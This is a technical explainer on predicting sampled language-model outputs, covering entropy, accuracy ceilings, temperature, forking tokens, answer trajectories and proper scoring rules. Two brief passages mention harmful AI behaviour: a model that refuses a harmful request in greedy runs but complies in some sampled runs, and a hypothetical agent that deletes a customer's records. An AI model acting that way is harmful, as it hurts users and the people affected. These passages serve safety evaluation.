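Entropy figures for language models often describe tokens or whole texts rather than the outcome being forecast. The entropy of a text is the sum of the expected entropies at each token. If a model makes an even two-way choice at each of 100 tokens, the text has 100 bits of entropy, and every possible text has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

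Total entropy alone does not determine how easy a text is to guess, since one text could have a probability of 50% while an enormous number of others share the rest. But if every step has one bit of entropy, whatever came before it, the exact text is hard to guess regardless of the distribution's shape. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Fano's inequality implies that the most likely token at each step has a probability of at most about 95.3%. Over 100 steps, no text can then have a probability above 0.953¹⁰⁰, or roughly 0.8%.

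Longer texts are even harder to predict, and the difficulty can grow faster than the length. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the entropy at each step as models continued encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. In base models, which have learned only to continue text, entropy per step rose as the output grew longer, while their loss on human-written text stayed flat or fell slightly. Larger models, up to about 70 billion parameters, did little better on the articles and stories. Lower temperatures, truncation and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduce the entropy.

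The meaning of an output can be nearly certain even when its wording is hard to predict. Suppose an output with 100 bits of entropy answers a yes-or-no question, and 95% of the probability belongs to texts that answer "yes". The answer then has 0.286 bits of entropy and an accuracy ceiling of 95%. The other 99.7 bits concern the wording, which a forecaster of the answer can ignore.

To compute entropy at the level of meaning, a researcher treats all texts with the same meaning as one outcome. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, illustrates this with a model that assesses a patient. The model's possible outputs are "urgent review" (with probability 0.45), "immediate escalation" (0.15), "routine follow-up" (0.25), "insufficient information" (0.10) and other responses (0.05). The first two both mean that the case is urgent, so they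 count as one outcome with probability 0.60. Grouping them raises the accuracy ceiling from 45% for forecasting the exact phrase to 60% for forecasting the meaning, and lowers the entropy from 1.98 to 1.49 bits.

Dixon then rewords the prompt, keeping the same information, and the probabilities of the two urgent phrases become 20% and 40%. The best forecast of the phrase changes and its accuracy ceiling drops to 40%, but the urgent meaning still has a probability of 60%.

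Grouping can never raise the entropy or lower the ceiling, because it only adds probabilities together. A rule that puts every text in one group has a ceiling of 100% but is useless. Dixon fixes the groups in advance and keeps a separate category for language that fits none of them. The alternative is to sort the generated texts into groups of equivalent meaning, an approach Dixon traces to work by Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues on "semantic entropy".

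Low entropy per token doesn't guarantee a predictable outcome. If a 100-token answer begins with an even choice between "yes" and "no" and every later token is certain, entropy averages only 0.01 bits per token, but the accuracy ceiling for forecasting the answer is still 50%.

### Temperature and a single choice

Temperature changes both entropy and the ceiling. When one token decides the outcome and only two tokens are possible, its effect is easy to calculate. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds between the tokens, and the software divides that difference by T. Odds of 0.7 to 0.3 therefore become

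(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/T)

| Temperature | Probability of the likelier token (the ceiling) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 0.623 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.881 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 0.968 |

If a single token decided the outcome on each of the developer's prompts, halving the temperature would raise the ceiling for the whole set from 86% to 90.3%, and doubling it would lower the ceiling to 83.1%. The ten evenly split prompts would stay at 50% at any temperature above zero, because dividing equal scores by the temperature leaves them equal.

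When several outputs count as the same outcome, a lower temperature can reduce the ceiling. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 or C with 0.25, and that B and C both lead to a tool call while A does not. At a temperature of 1, the call rate is 60%, which is also the ceiling. At 0.5, A's share grows to 46.4% and the ceiling falls to 53.6%. The outcome is an even split near 0.4, and below that the ceiling rises again, towards 100% for "no call". A developer who turns down the temperature to make an agent more predictable may therefore make it less predictable over part of the range. When a call depends on many tokens, the developer can't work out the effect from the overall call rate alone and has to run the model again at the new setting.

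### Models told to choose at random

A prompt that asks for randomness may not produce the distribution it specifies. Suppose a user tells a model to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. The accuracy ceiling is 70% if the model gives the two tokens those probabilities, which it could do because the sampler supplies the randomness.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tried this with gpt-4o (2024). They made 200 separate calls for each instruction at temperature 1. The model answered A every time with the 70/30 instruction, and B every time when they swapped the percentages. They also asked for several kinds of uniformly random picks.

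| Instruction | Most common answer | Share of calls | Ceiling if the model had complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A | 100% | 70% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 3.8% |

A predictor that always forecast 42 would be right about 78 times as often as the instruction implies. When 42 was forbidden, the model favoured 37 instead, picking it in 52% of calls.

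The probability is already concentrated on A before the sampler draws. Under the 70/30 instruction, A's score was 14.75 higher than B's, giving A odds of about 2.5 million to one at a temperature of 1. Without the instruction the gap was 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made A even more likely. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering the split would take a temperature near 17, but the service allows at most 2, where the odds would still be about 1,600 to one.

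When asked for the probabilities in a single reply, the model nevertheless gave 70% and 30%. Jang and colleagues compared answers with targets by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for single picks and 0.03 for stated distributions. The stated 70% matched the instruction but not how often the model picked that option across separate calls. A forecaster who used it as that frequency would set the ceiling at 70% when it was close to 100%.

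Asking the model to reason through a random procedure did not help much. In one test, it had to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and then pick A if the number fell below 0.7. All its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always picked A.

Other models vary widely in how often they repeat their most common answer. In the same team's tests of integers from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 returned its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls and gave 59 different numbers. These rates imply accuracy ceilings of about 100% and 11%. With the 70/30 instruction, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77% of calls, fairly close to the requested 70%.

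Instruction tuning seems to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions and found that the average distance from the target was about 0.2 before tuning and between 0.34 and 0.54 after. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the models' full probability distributions over numbers instead of counting picks, and found that the tuned model's distribution was less uniform in all 15 usable pairs. Training might also reverse the effect, judging by the title of *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026).

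Larger tests confirm that the problem is widespread. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, requested numbers from 15 statistical distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each, and ten of their 11 models failed on every distribution. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, set 448 tasks that either named a distribution or described a random process in words or code. They made 100 calls per task and used a statistical test to compare the answers with the true distribution. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.64% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.70%. These pass rates can't be converted into accuracy ceilings, because a model that fails the test may be easy to predict, if it always gives the same number, or hard to predict, if it spreads its answers widely around the wrong value.

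The pattern has exceptions. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested came close to uniform when choosing random four-digit PINs. Several models were also nearly even on coin flips in one language and heavily biased in another. The ceiling for a "random" choice therefore has to be estimated from repeated runs of the exact prompt.

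Answers are similarly concentrated when a model imitates survey respondents. Jang and colleagues described five invented people to gpt-4o and asked for each person's answers to 20 opinion questions with five options, repeating each pairing of person and question 50 times. The answer never changed in 57 of the 100 pairings. The mean entropy was 0.145 nats, or 0.209 bits. Fano's inequality and its converse put the ceiling for forecasting these answers between 89.5% and 97.6%, although an entropy estimate from 50 runs tends to be slightly low. Someone who treated the repeated answers as independent draws from a varied population would expect them to be much harder to predict.

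## How the ceiling changes while the text is being written

The 86% ceiling for the developer's 100 prompts applies to forecasts made before the model writes anything. Once the sampler has drawn some tokens, a forecaster who reads them knows how those draws turned out and can often do better. The prompt together with the text so far is the prefix, and each prefix has its own outcome distribution. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define it as a sum over every way the text could continue. In the notation of the earlier sections:

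p(y | s) = Σ_c P(c | s) · 1[r(s, c) = y]

Here, s is the prefix, c is a complete continuation, and P(c | s) is the probability that the model writes c after s. The last factor is 1 if the reading rule r returns outcome y for the finished text, and 0 otherwise. When the prefix is only the prompt, this is the outcome distribution from the earlier sections. After the model writes the last token, the text is complete, so one outcome has probability 1.

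On a hypothetical prompt, the model starts with word A in half its runs and word B in the other half. It calls the tool with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B.

| Time of forecast | Probability of a call | Best forecast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | 0.55 | call | 55% |
| After A | 0.9 | call | 90% |
| After B | 0.2 | no call | 80% |

A forecaster who waits for the first word is right in 85% of runs on average, compared with 55% for one who doesn't.

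### Why the ceiling rises on average

The average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55, which was the probability of a call before the first word. The same holds for any prefix and any outcome:

Σ_v P(v | s) p(y | s, v) = p(y | s)

where v runs over the possible next tokens. Every continuation begins with some next token, so the left side is the sum over continuations again, sorted by first token. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), which applies the idea to text generation, compares it to a fair game, in which a player expects to hold the same amount after the next round as now.

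The ceiling behaves like a favourable game, in which the player expects to gain or break even. Whichever token comes next, the new ceiling is at least the new probability of the outcome that used to be likeliest. Those new probabilities average out to the old ceiling, so

Σ_v P(v | s) max_y p(y | s, v) ≥ max_y p(y | s)

The two sides are equal when the same outcome is a best forecast after every possible next token. Suppose each of the developer's 70% prompts has two equally common opening tokens, one followed by a call in 90% of runs and the other in 50%. "Call" is a best forecast after both, so reading the token doesn't improve the forecast and the average ceiling stays at 70%, although the ceiling falls to 50% in runs that take the second opening. If the opening token also determines the outcome on the ten evenly split prompts, the ceiling for the whole set rises from 86% to 91%.

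The martingale property also limits how often a run can turn against the original forecast. If a prompt leads to a call in 70% of runs, the other 30% end without one. Some runs reach a prefix after which "no call" has a probability of at least 90%. At least 90% of those runs end without a call, but only 30% of all runs do, so at most a third of all runs can reach such a prefix. In general, an outcome that starts with probability p reaches probability r in at most p/r of runs.

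A forecaster can't expect the call rate to be higher fifty tokens from now, because the present rate already averages over everything that could happen in those fifty tokens. A plot can mislead on this point if it includes only runs that ended in a call. Its curves will rise on average because it leaves out the runs in which the rate fell to zero.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses "martingale property" for a different condition, that a model that has seen a series of data points makes the same prediction for the next point as for later ones. A model can violate that condition, but the equation above always holds as long as the sampler draws the next token with the same settings as the continuations.

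### Stating when a forecast is made

In the example with words A and B, a predictor cannot reach 80% accuracy if it forecasts before the first word, but the ceiling is above 80% if it forecasts after that word. An accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the position in the text where the forecast was made, as well as the reading rule. Some probes forecast at the end of every sentence, and each of those positions has its own ceiling.

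The forecaster should be able to recognise the position at the time, as with "after 50 tokens" or "after the first sentence". "Halfway through the answer" depends on the answer's length, which nobody knows until it ends. If a model's refusals take 40 tokens and its full answers take 400, telling the forecaster that token 20 is the halfway point reveals that the answer is a refusal.

### Forking tokens

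The ceiling can rise gradually over a long text or jump at a single token. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the term "forking token" for a token where writing another likely token instead would have led to a very different outcome. Their paper was released in 2024 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, the model generated one answer greedily, always taking the most likely token. At each position in that answer, the study listed up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. The continuations' final answers gave an outcome distribution for every position, and a statistical model searched the series of distributions for abrupt changes. This took about a million tokens per question.

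The statistical model detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of the answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of the answers in four sets of maths and knowledge questions, and 7% of short stories. It detected none in a simple task about tracking a coin, where GPT-3.5's answer was usually certain from the start.

For one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one for the first 33 tokens, with a probability of around 40% at the start. At token 34 the greedy answer continued with "Mia", from the name Mia Sara, and that wrong answer immediately became almost certain. This factual error raised the ceiling from about 40% to nearly 100%.

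Forks can also occur at tokens that look unimportant. Bigelow and colleagues found one at an opening parenthesis on a maths question. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three maths problems in which the greedy answer of a small Llama model went wrong after a comma, a full stop or the word "The". In one, a full stop where the sentence could have continued led to a solution that left out ten copies of a manuscript. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such forks are.

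Token probabilities are a poor guide to where the forks are. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it marked an abrupt change, and many of the clearest forks were at tokens the model was likely to write. High entropy at a position doesn't establish a fork either. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that a model may be uncertain between "company" and "company's" without the choice affecting the answer. Both papers' methods compare what happens after each alternative.

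A fork raises the average ceiling very little if the sampler is almost certain to take one branch. If one token has a 95% probability and leads to a call, and the alternative has a 5% probability and leads to no call, reading the token raises the ceiling from 95% to 100%. If the two tokens were equally likely, reading the token would raise it from 50% to 100%.

Kortukov and colleagues worked sentence by sentence and completed each partial response ten times. On one prompt from a refusal test, a response that opened with "Okay, so I need to" had an estimated 70% chance of ending in compliance, compared with 40% for one that opened with "Alright, so I need to". Each estimate comes from only ten completions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

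Some of the 2024 results need careful interpretation because Bigelow and colleagues decoded the base text greedily and weighted the sampled texts by probability. The martingale argument does not apply along a greedy text, so an outcome's probability can drift steadily up or down. More likely texts already appear more often in a sample, so the weights count their probability twice and may make the outcome look more certain than it was.

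They also estimated the chance that sampling would complete an answer without picking a token that sharply shifts the outcome distribution. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks, which suggests that most runs include a sharp shift. But the coin task's average of 20% is hard to reconcile with the model's near-certainty on that task. With two outcomes, a shift counted as sharp if it was at least 42 percentage points. If the usual answer starts at 98%, the martingale argument allows such a shift in at most about 5% of runs, far below the 80% implied by the coin task's average.

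### Cheaper estimates of where the forks are

With only 30 continuations per alternative, the estimated probabilities fluctuate from token to token even where the true probabilities are steady. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the fluctuation reflects real change. They generated 1.77 billion tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models answering 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations per alternative, and increased this to 1,000 for two of the questions. With more continuations, the curves became smooth almost everywhere and kept sharp steps only at the forks, so most of the jaggedness in curves based on fewer continuations comes from sampling error.

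They used this pattern to reduce the number of continuations needed. Their method splits the text into segments at abrupt changes, then pools the counts from neighbouring positions within each segment, giving the nearest positions the most weight. When they resampled one of the models at every fourth token, pooling made 30 continuations about as accurate as 99 without it, but it did not improve accuracy at 100 continuations.

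The savings in computation are largest where the outcome distribution barely changes. The smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts at the biggest forks, and resampling only every 16 tokens largely missed the forks. A developer can estimate roughly how predictable an answer is with much less computation, but finding the exact token where the ceiling jumps still takes a lot. An AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

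### How answers settle during reasoning

In a larger study, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues examined whole reasoning texts instead of single tokens. They ran sixteen open-weight models, with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of maths and science questions. They sampled one reasoning text per question, then sampled 16 continuations from every sixteenth token of that text. They call the resulting series of distributions an answer-distribution trajectory. The martingale argument does apply to the base text, because it was sampled with the same settings as the continuations.

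The most likely answer often changed as the text was written. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but probability then shifted to 18. When probability moves gradually from one answer to another, the ceiling drops to 50% when they are equally likely, and the run is harder to forecast at that point than at the start. Some of the recorded changes are probably noise, since 16 continuations are too few to reliably rank two nearly tied answers.

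Entropy does not reveal such a change because it does not depend on which answer is ahead. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues point out that a steady 90/10 split and a steady 10/90 split have the same entropy. The two splits also have the same ceiling but opposite best forecasts. In their data, texts with closely matching entropy curves could differ in which answer was ahead.

They also measured when an answer settled, defined as the point from which one answer keeps at least 80% of the probability until the end. From then on the ceiling is at least 80%, but a forecaster can't recognise the point when it comes, because it depends on the rest of the text. The settling point varied more between texts by the same model on the same benchmark (a standard deviation of 0.32 of the text's length) than between the averages of different models (0.16). Forecasting after a fixed number of tokens, such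 as 100, will therefore be too early for some texts and later than necessary for others.

Instruction-tuned models tended to settle earlier than their base versions and to change their leading answer less often. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 delayed settling, although the team tested this on only four models and one benchmark. Some runs had still not settled when the reasoning ended. The team classed some wrong answers separately as "stochastic misses", in which the correct answer was still the likeliest after the last reasoning token but the model gave another. A forecaster who knew the exact distribution at that point would have predicted the correct answer, and so would have been wrong about the output.

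### The greedy run as a forecast

A simple way to forecast a run is to generate the text greedily and assume that the run will have the same outcome. This works, apart from rounding differences, if the deployed model also decodes greedily, but it can give the wrong forecast if the model samples.

Suppose the first token can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A leads to outcome X, while B and C lead to Y. The greedy run picks A and ends in X.

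| Forecast | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| The outcome of the greedy run (X) | 40% |
| The outcome of one sampled trial run | 52% |
| The likeliest outcome (Y) | 60% |

A forecast from one trial run imitates the model, so it is right with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. This isn't a good forecast, but it is better than the greedy run because a trial run ends in Y more often than in X. The most common outcome of many trial runs would almost always be Y, so forecasting that outcome would bring accuracy close to the 60% ceiling.

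The greedy run fails here because it follows the most likely token, while the ceiling depends on the total probability of all the texts with the same outcome. Searching more thoroughly for the most likely complete text would not help. For example, if each first token leads to only one text, the search would still find the text ending in X, which is the most likely of the three at 40%.

Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that choosing the most likely token at each step does not maximize the probability of the whole sequence, so greedy decoding may not find the most likely text. For example, a first token with a probability of 0.6 might lead to ten equally likely texts, each with a total probability of 0.06, while the alternative leads to a single text with a probability of 0.4. Aboulalaâ also shows that sampling one token at a time gives an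 exact draw from the distribution over whole texts, so repeated trial runs reveal the outcome distribution, unlike the greedy run.

On the developer's 100 prompts, the greedy run's accuracy depends on how it ends on the 30 prompts with a 70% call rate. The accuracy ranges from 74%, if the run ends in a call on none of them, to the 86% ceiling, if it ends in a call on all of them. The call rates alone do not determine where in that range it falls.

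Bigelow and colleagues found real cases of this failure. When they sampled 300 complete answers to the question about the actress, Robin Tunney was the most common answer, although the greedy run had ended with Mia Sara. In one maths problem, the correct answer, 21, had most of the probability at the start, but the greedy run gave 3,528. By the end of both greedy texts, the model was almost certain of the wrong answer. That certainty applies only to runs that have already produced the same text, so using it to forecast a new run would be badly overconfident.

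Safety testers face the same problem when they judge a model by its greedy answers. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes greedy evaluation as the dominant practice in robustness research. A model that refuses a harmful request in its greedy run may still comply in a substantial share of sampled runs.

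## Scoring forecasts that are given as probabilities

Accuracy is a poor measure of forecasts given as probabilities. Suppose a predictor gives the exact call rate for 70 of the developer's 100 prompts but gives 90% for the other 30, where the true rate is 70%. This overconfidence doesn't lower its accuracy, which still reaches the 86% ceiling. But a developer who trusted the 90% figure would expect three of those 30 runs to end without a call, when the true average is nine.

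*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks for language models that forecast real-world events. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% both predict that it will happen, so both are right 60% of the time. To tell them apart, the paper uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This difference averages 0.24 for the forecaster who says 60% and 0.40 for the one who says 100%.

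### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory to a 1956 result by McCarthy and to work in the 1970s on forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. The usual definitions are those in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward, but machine learning researchers more often treat it as a loss, so that lower is better.

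Let p be the true outcome distribution, q the forecast, and ℓ(q, y) the loss when outcome y occurs. The expected loss is

L(q, p) = Σ p(y) ℓ(q, y)

A rule is proper if no forecast ever has a lower expected loss than the true distribution:

L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for all p and q

It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster minimizes expected loss only by stating the probabilities they believe.

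The two most common strictly proper rules are the Brier score and log loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, let q be the stated probability of "call", and let y be 1 if the run has a call and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Log loss = −log₂ q if y = 1, and −log₂(1 − q) if y = 0

If the model calls the tool, a forecast of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 and a log loss of 0.152 bits. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.81 and 3.322 bits.

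Published Brier scores follow more than one convention. With three or more outcomes, the usual formula adds the squared differences for every outcome. For two outcomes, this formula gives twice the score of the single-probability form above, so readers have to check which form a paper uses before comparing scores.

Accuracy also corresponds to a scoring rule, zero-one loss. The loss is 0 if the outcome with the highest stated probability occurs and 1 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. The rule is proper because a forecaster who states the true probabilities always gives the most likely outcome the highest probability, which minimizes the expected loss. It isn't strictly proper, because if a prompt produces one of two outputs 70% of the time, every forecast that gives that output more than 50% has the same expected loss. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman,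 Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares log loss, the Brier score and zero-one loss, and notes that only zero-one loss isn't strictly proper.

### Entropy plus divergence

Any expected loss splits into a part that depends only on the true distribution and a part that depends on the forecast's error. Adding and subtracting L(p, p) gives

L(q, p) = L(p, p) + [L(q, p) − L(p, p)]

L(p, p) is the generalized entropy of the true distribution. The bracket is the divergence of the forecast from the true distribution. If the rule is proper, the divergence is never negative, and if it is strictly proper, the divergence is zero only for the exact forecast. So

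expected loss = generalized entropy + divergence

The average generalized entropy over the prompts is the irreducible loss, which remains even when every forecast equals the true distribution. The average divergence over the prompts is the excess loss.

For the Brier score, multiplying out the squares gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The entropy term is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and the divergence is the squared error of the stated probability. For log loss,

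−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂(p / q)

The entropy term is ordinary entropy in bits, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For zero-one loss, the entropy term is 1 − max p, which is the Bayes error rate. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) uses "Bayes loss" for the general quantity, the lowest expected loss any available choice can achieve.

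On the 100 prompts, the irreducible Brier score is 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.088. The irreducible log loss is the mean entropy, 0.364 bits. The overconfident predictor, which assigns 0.9 instead of 0.7 on 30 prompts, adds 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012 to the Brier score. Its divergence is 0.222 bits on each of those prompts, which adds 0.067 bits to the average log loss.

| Forecasts | Error rate | Brier score | Log loss (bits) |
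|---|---|---|---|
| True call rates | 14% | 0.088 | 0.364 |
| 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 14% | 0.100 | 0.431 |
| 1 instead of 0.7 | 14% | 0.115 | infinite |
| 0.56 on every prompt | 44% | 0.246 | 0.990 |

A graph of expected loss against the true call rate p shows why zero-one loss misses the overconfidence. Each fixed forecast is a straight line on this graph, because its expected loss is an average of two fixed losses with weights p and 1 − p. For the Brier score, the entropy p(1 − p) is an arch. The line for a forecast q touches the arch at p = q and lies above it everywhere else, and the vertical gap is the excess loss. For zero-one loss, the entropy is two straight lines that rise to meet at p = 0.5. The line for every forecast above 0.5 runs along the right-hand one, so a forecast of 0.9 has no excess loss at p = 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general result, which in terms of losses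 is that every proper rule has a concave entropy curve, and that the curve of a strictly proper rule has no straight stretches.

The Brier score and log loss can rank the same two errors differently. Suppose a prompt produces an outcome 70% of the time. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 are equally far from the true probability, so they have the same expected Brier score, 0.25. The expected log loss is 1.103 bits for the forecast of 0.9 and 1 bit for the forecast of 0.5, so under log loss the overconfident forecast is worse than treating the outcome as a coin flip. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Savage that if the divergence of a proper rule for two outcomes stays the same when forecast and truth are swapped, the divergence has to be a multiple of the squared difference, as in the Brier score.

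The irreducible Brier score, summed over outcomes, is 0.176, which matches the 17.6% error rate of a predictor that imitates the model. Hofman and colleagues note that the entropy term of the Brier score, also known as Gini impurity, always equals that error rate.

The right scoring rule depends on what the forecasts are for. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, studies systems that may decline the cases they are least sure of. They show that declining works best when the measure of uncertainty comes from the same loss that later judges the remaining answers. The choice of loss can reverse which of two cases counts as more uncertain. For example, the earlier 60/40 split has less entropy than the three-way split but a higher error rate. If a developer can hand only one of these two prompts to a human, handing over the 60/40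 prompt reduces wrong guesses more, while handing over the three-way prompt reduces log loss more.

### Absolute error and other improper scores

Absolute error, the plain difference between the stated probability and the result, looks like a natural alternative to the squared difference. But it is improper for single outcomes. On a prompt with call rate p, the expected absolute error of a forecast q is

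p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

When the true probability p is 0.7, the expected absolute error of a forecast q is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls steadily as q rises. The expected error is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9, and 0.30 for 1. Over the 100 prompts, the predictor with the true call rates has a mean absolute error of 0.176, while the overconfident one has 0.152. A developer who chose between them by this measure would pick the worse one, and a probe trained to minimize it would learn to output probabilities of 0 or 1.

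Scoring a forecaster by the average probability it gave to the outcome that occurred has the same fault. With two outcomes, this average is one minus the absolute error. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, point out that a forecaster maximizes it by putting a probability of 1 on the most frequent outcome.

Absolute error works when the target is the call rate itself. If the developer has run a prompt thousands of times, the difference between the forecast and the measured rate is smallest when the forecast is right. With only one run per prompt, the measured rate is always 0 or 1, so absolute error again favors rounding the forecast to 0 or 1.

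### The best possible AUC and explained variance

Many papers report a predictor's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For a sampled model, even a predictor that knows every outcome distribution usually scores below 1.

With one run of each of the 100 prompts, the expected counts are as follows.

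| True call rate | Runs with a call | Runs without a call |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 21 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 0% | 0 | 30 |

There are 56 × 44 = 2,464 ways to pair a run that has a call with one that doesn't. If the predictor ranks runs by the true call rate of their prompts, it puts 2,205 pairs in the right order and ties 214. The other 45 are in the wrong order because a run with a call on a 50% prompt ranks below a run without one on a 70% prompt. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (2,205 + 107) / 2,464 = 0.938.

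No other ranking can beat ordering prompts by call rate, highest first. When two prompts with call rates a > b are each run once and only one run has a call, that run is more likely to come from the prompt with rate a, because a(1 − b) is larger than b(1 − a). Ranking that prompt first therefore gets more pairs right.

A predictor with an AUC above 0.9 can still make many wrong guesses. The one with an AUC of 0.938 is wrong in 14% of runs. Its AUC is high because about 85% of the pairs include a run from a prompt whose outcome is certain, and those pairs are easy to rank. Even a predictor that can't distinguish the 70% prompts from the 50% ones has an AUC of 0.926. On the 40 unsettled prompts alone, the best possible AUC is only 0.582.

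AUC also depends only on the order of the forecasts. The overconfident predictor has an AUC of 0.938 too, because 0.9 still lies between 0.5 and 1. Dividing every forecast by 100 would make the probabilities far too low but leave the AUC unchanged.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting whether a language model will answer a question correctly, recommends AUC for comparing predictors across models with different accuracy, because the AUCs of perfect and random predictors don't depend on the share of correct answers. It also states that a perfect predictor has a Brier score of 0. Both statements hold if "perfect" means knowing each run's outcome in advance. For a predictor that can't foresee the sampler's draws, the best possible AUC and Brier score depend on the mix of prompts, so published AUCs from different prompt sets aren't directly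 comparable.

Explained variance also has a ceiling. The variance of the outcome over the 100 prompts is 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246, which is also the Brier score of a predictor that always predicts the overall call rate. Predicting each prompt's exact call rate lowers the score to 0.088. The exact rates therefore explain 0.158 of the 0.246, or 64% of the variance, and the other 36% comes from the sampler. A researcher whose probe explained 60% of the variance might look for missing information, although the probe would already be close to the 64% ceiling.

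Weather forecasters use a similar comparison, the skill score, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as a way to allow for some places and seasons being harder to predict than others. Written for losses, it is

skill = (reference loss − forecast loss) / (reference loss − optimal loss)

The reference is usually a forecast based on long-run frequencies, like the overall call rate of 56%. The optimal forecast is usually one that gave a probability of 100% to what happened, with a loss of 0. By that standard, the true call rates have a skill of 64%. If the optimum is instead the irreducible loss of 0.088, the true call rates have a skill of 100% and the overconfident predictor has a skill of 92%. This second measure better shows how much a predictor could still improve.

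Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The reference forecast's loss depends on the same outcomes, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. For example, if the call rate is 70% and the reference forecast is a constant 56%, a forecaster maximizes the expected Brier skill score on a single run by reporting 79%. As Gneiting and Raftery report, Murphy showed in 1973 that this gain becomes negligible for the Brier score as the number of forecasts grows.

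Real-world events happen only once, so nobody can measure the irreducible loss in forecasting them. Yang and colleagues use prediction-market prices as a reference because raw Brier scores depend on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the events. On 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, but it is unknown how much of either score was avoidable.

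### Rare outcomes

Some of the outcomes that operators most want to forecast are very rare, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. Suppose this happens in one run in 1,000. A forecast of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.001000, while the exact forecast has 0.000999. Detecting that difference would take a large number of runs. Under log loss, the forecast of zero has an infinite expected loss, because the loss is infinite whenever a deletion occurs.

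Infinite losses can also arise by accident. If a developer runs a prompt that produces a call 70% of the time, there is a 2.8% chance that all ten of ten runs will include a call. Across 30 such prompts, the chance of this happening at least once is about 58%. Using the observed share as the forecast would then put the probability of a call at 100%, and the loss would be infinite if a later run had no call. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary run with a call and one without, which turns ten out of ten into 11 out of 12, or 92%.

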